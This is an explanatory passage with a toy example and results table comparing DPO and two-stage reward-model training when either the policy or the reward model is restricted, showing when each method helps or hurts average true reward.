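Suppose short answers have a true reward of 0, medium ones 1 and long ones −1, and β = 1. The preference data are unlimited and follow the Bradley-Terry model. A restricted policy can only shift towards longer or shorter answers, changing the odds by the same factor at each step in length. A restricted reward model can only add or subtract the same amount at each step. In the table, "even" means the data compare all three pairs of lengths equally often, and "sampled" means the pairs come from the starting policy.

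| Restricted network | Training | Short | Medium | Long | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None (starting policy) | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 0.38 |
| Policy | Two-stage | 43.9% | 53.5% | 2.6% | 0.51 |
| Policy | DPO, even | 69.9% | 29.7% | 0.5% | 0.29 |
| Policy | DPO, sampled | 39.2% | 57.4% | 3.3% | 0.54 |
| Reward model | Two-stage, even | 69.9% | 29.7% | 0.5% | 0.29 |
| Reward model | DPO, even | 36.1% | 63.7% | 0.2% | 0.63 |

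If the policy is restricted, DPO on the even data makes it worse. Two-thirds of the pairs include a long answer, so the policy learns to avoid long answers, even though it rarely wrote them and needed to write more medium ones. Two-stage training weighs each kind of answer by how often the policy writes it, so it moves the policy in the right direction. DPO does too when its pairs come from the starting policy. The policy then earns a slightly higher average reward than under two-stage training, but it also moves further from the reference, and the added KL penalty outweighs the extra reward.

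If the reward model is restricted instead, DPO has the advantage. The reward model learns that shorter is better, and two-stage training passes this mistake on to the policy. DPO avoids the mistake by learning from the original preferences.

DPO loses this advantage when a reward model labels its pairs, because the pipeline then also has two stages. In the example, the restricted reward model would always label the short answer as better than the medium one, and DPO would train the policy to write shorter answers.
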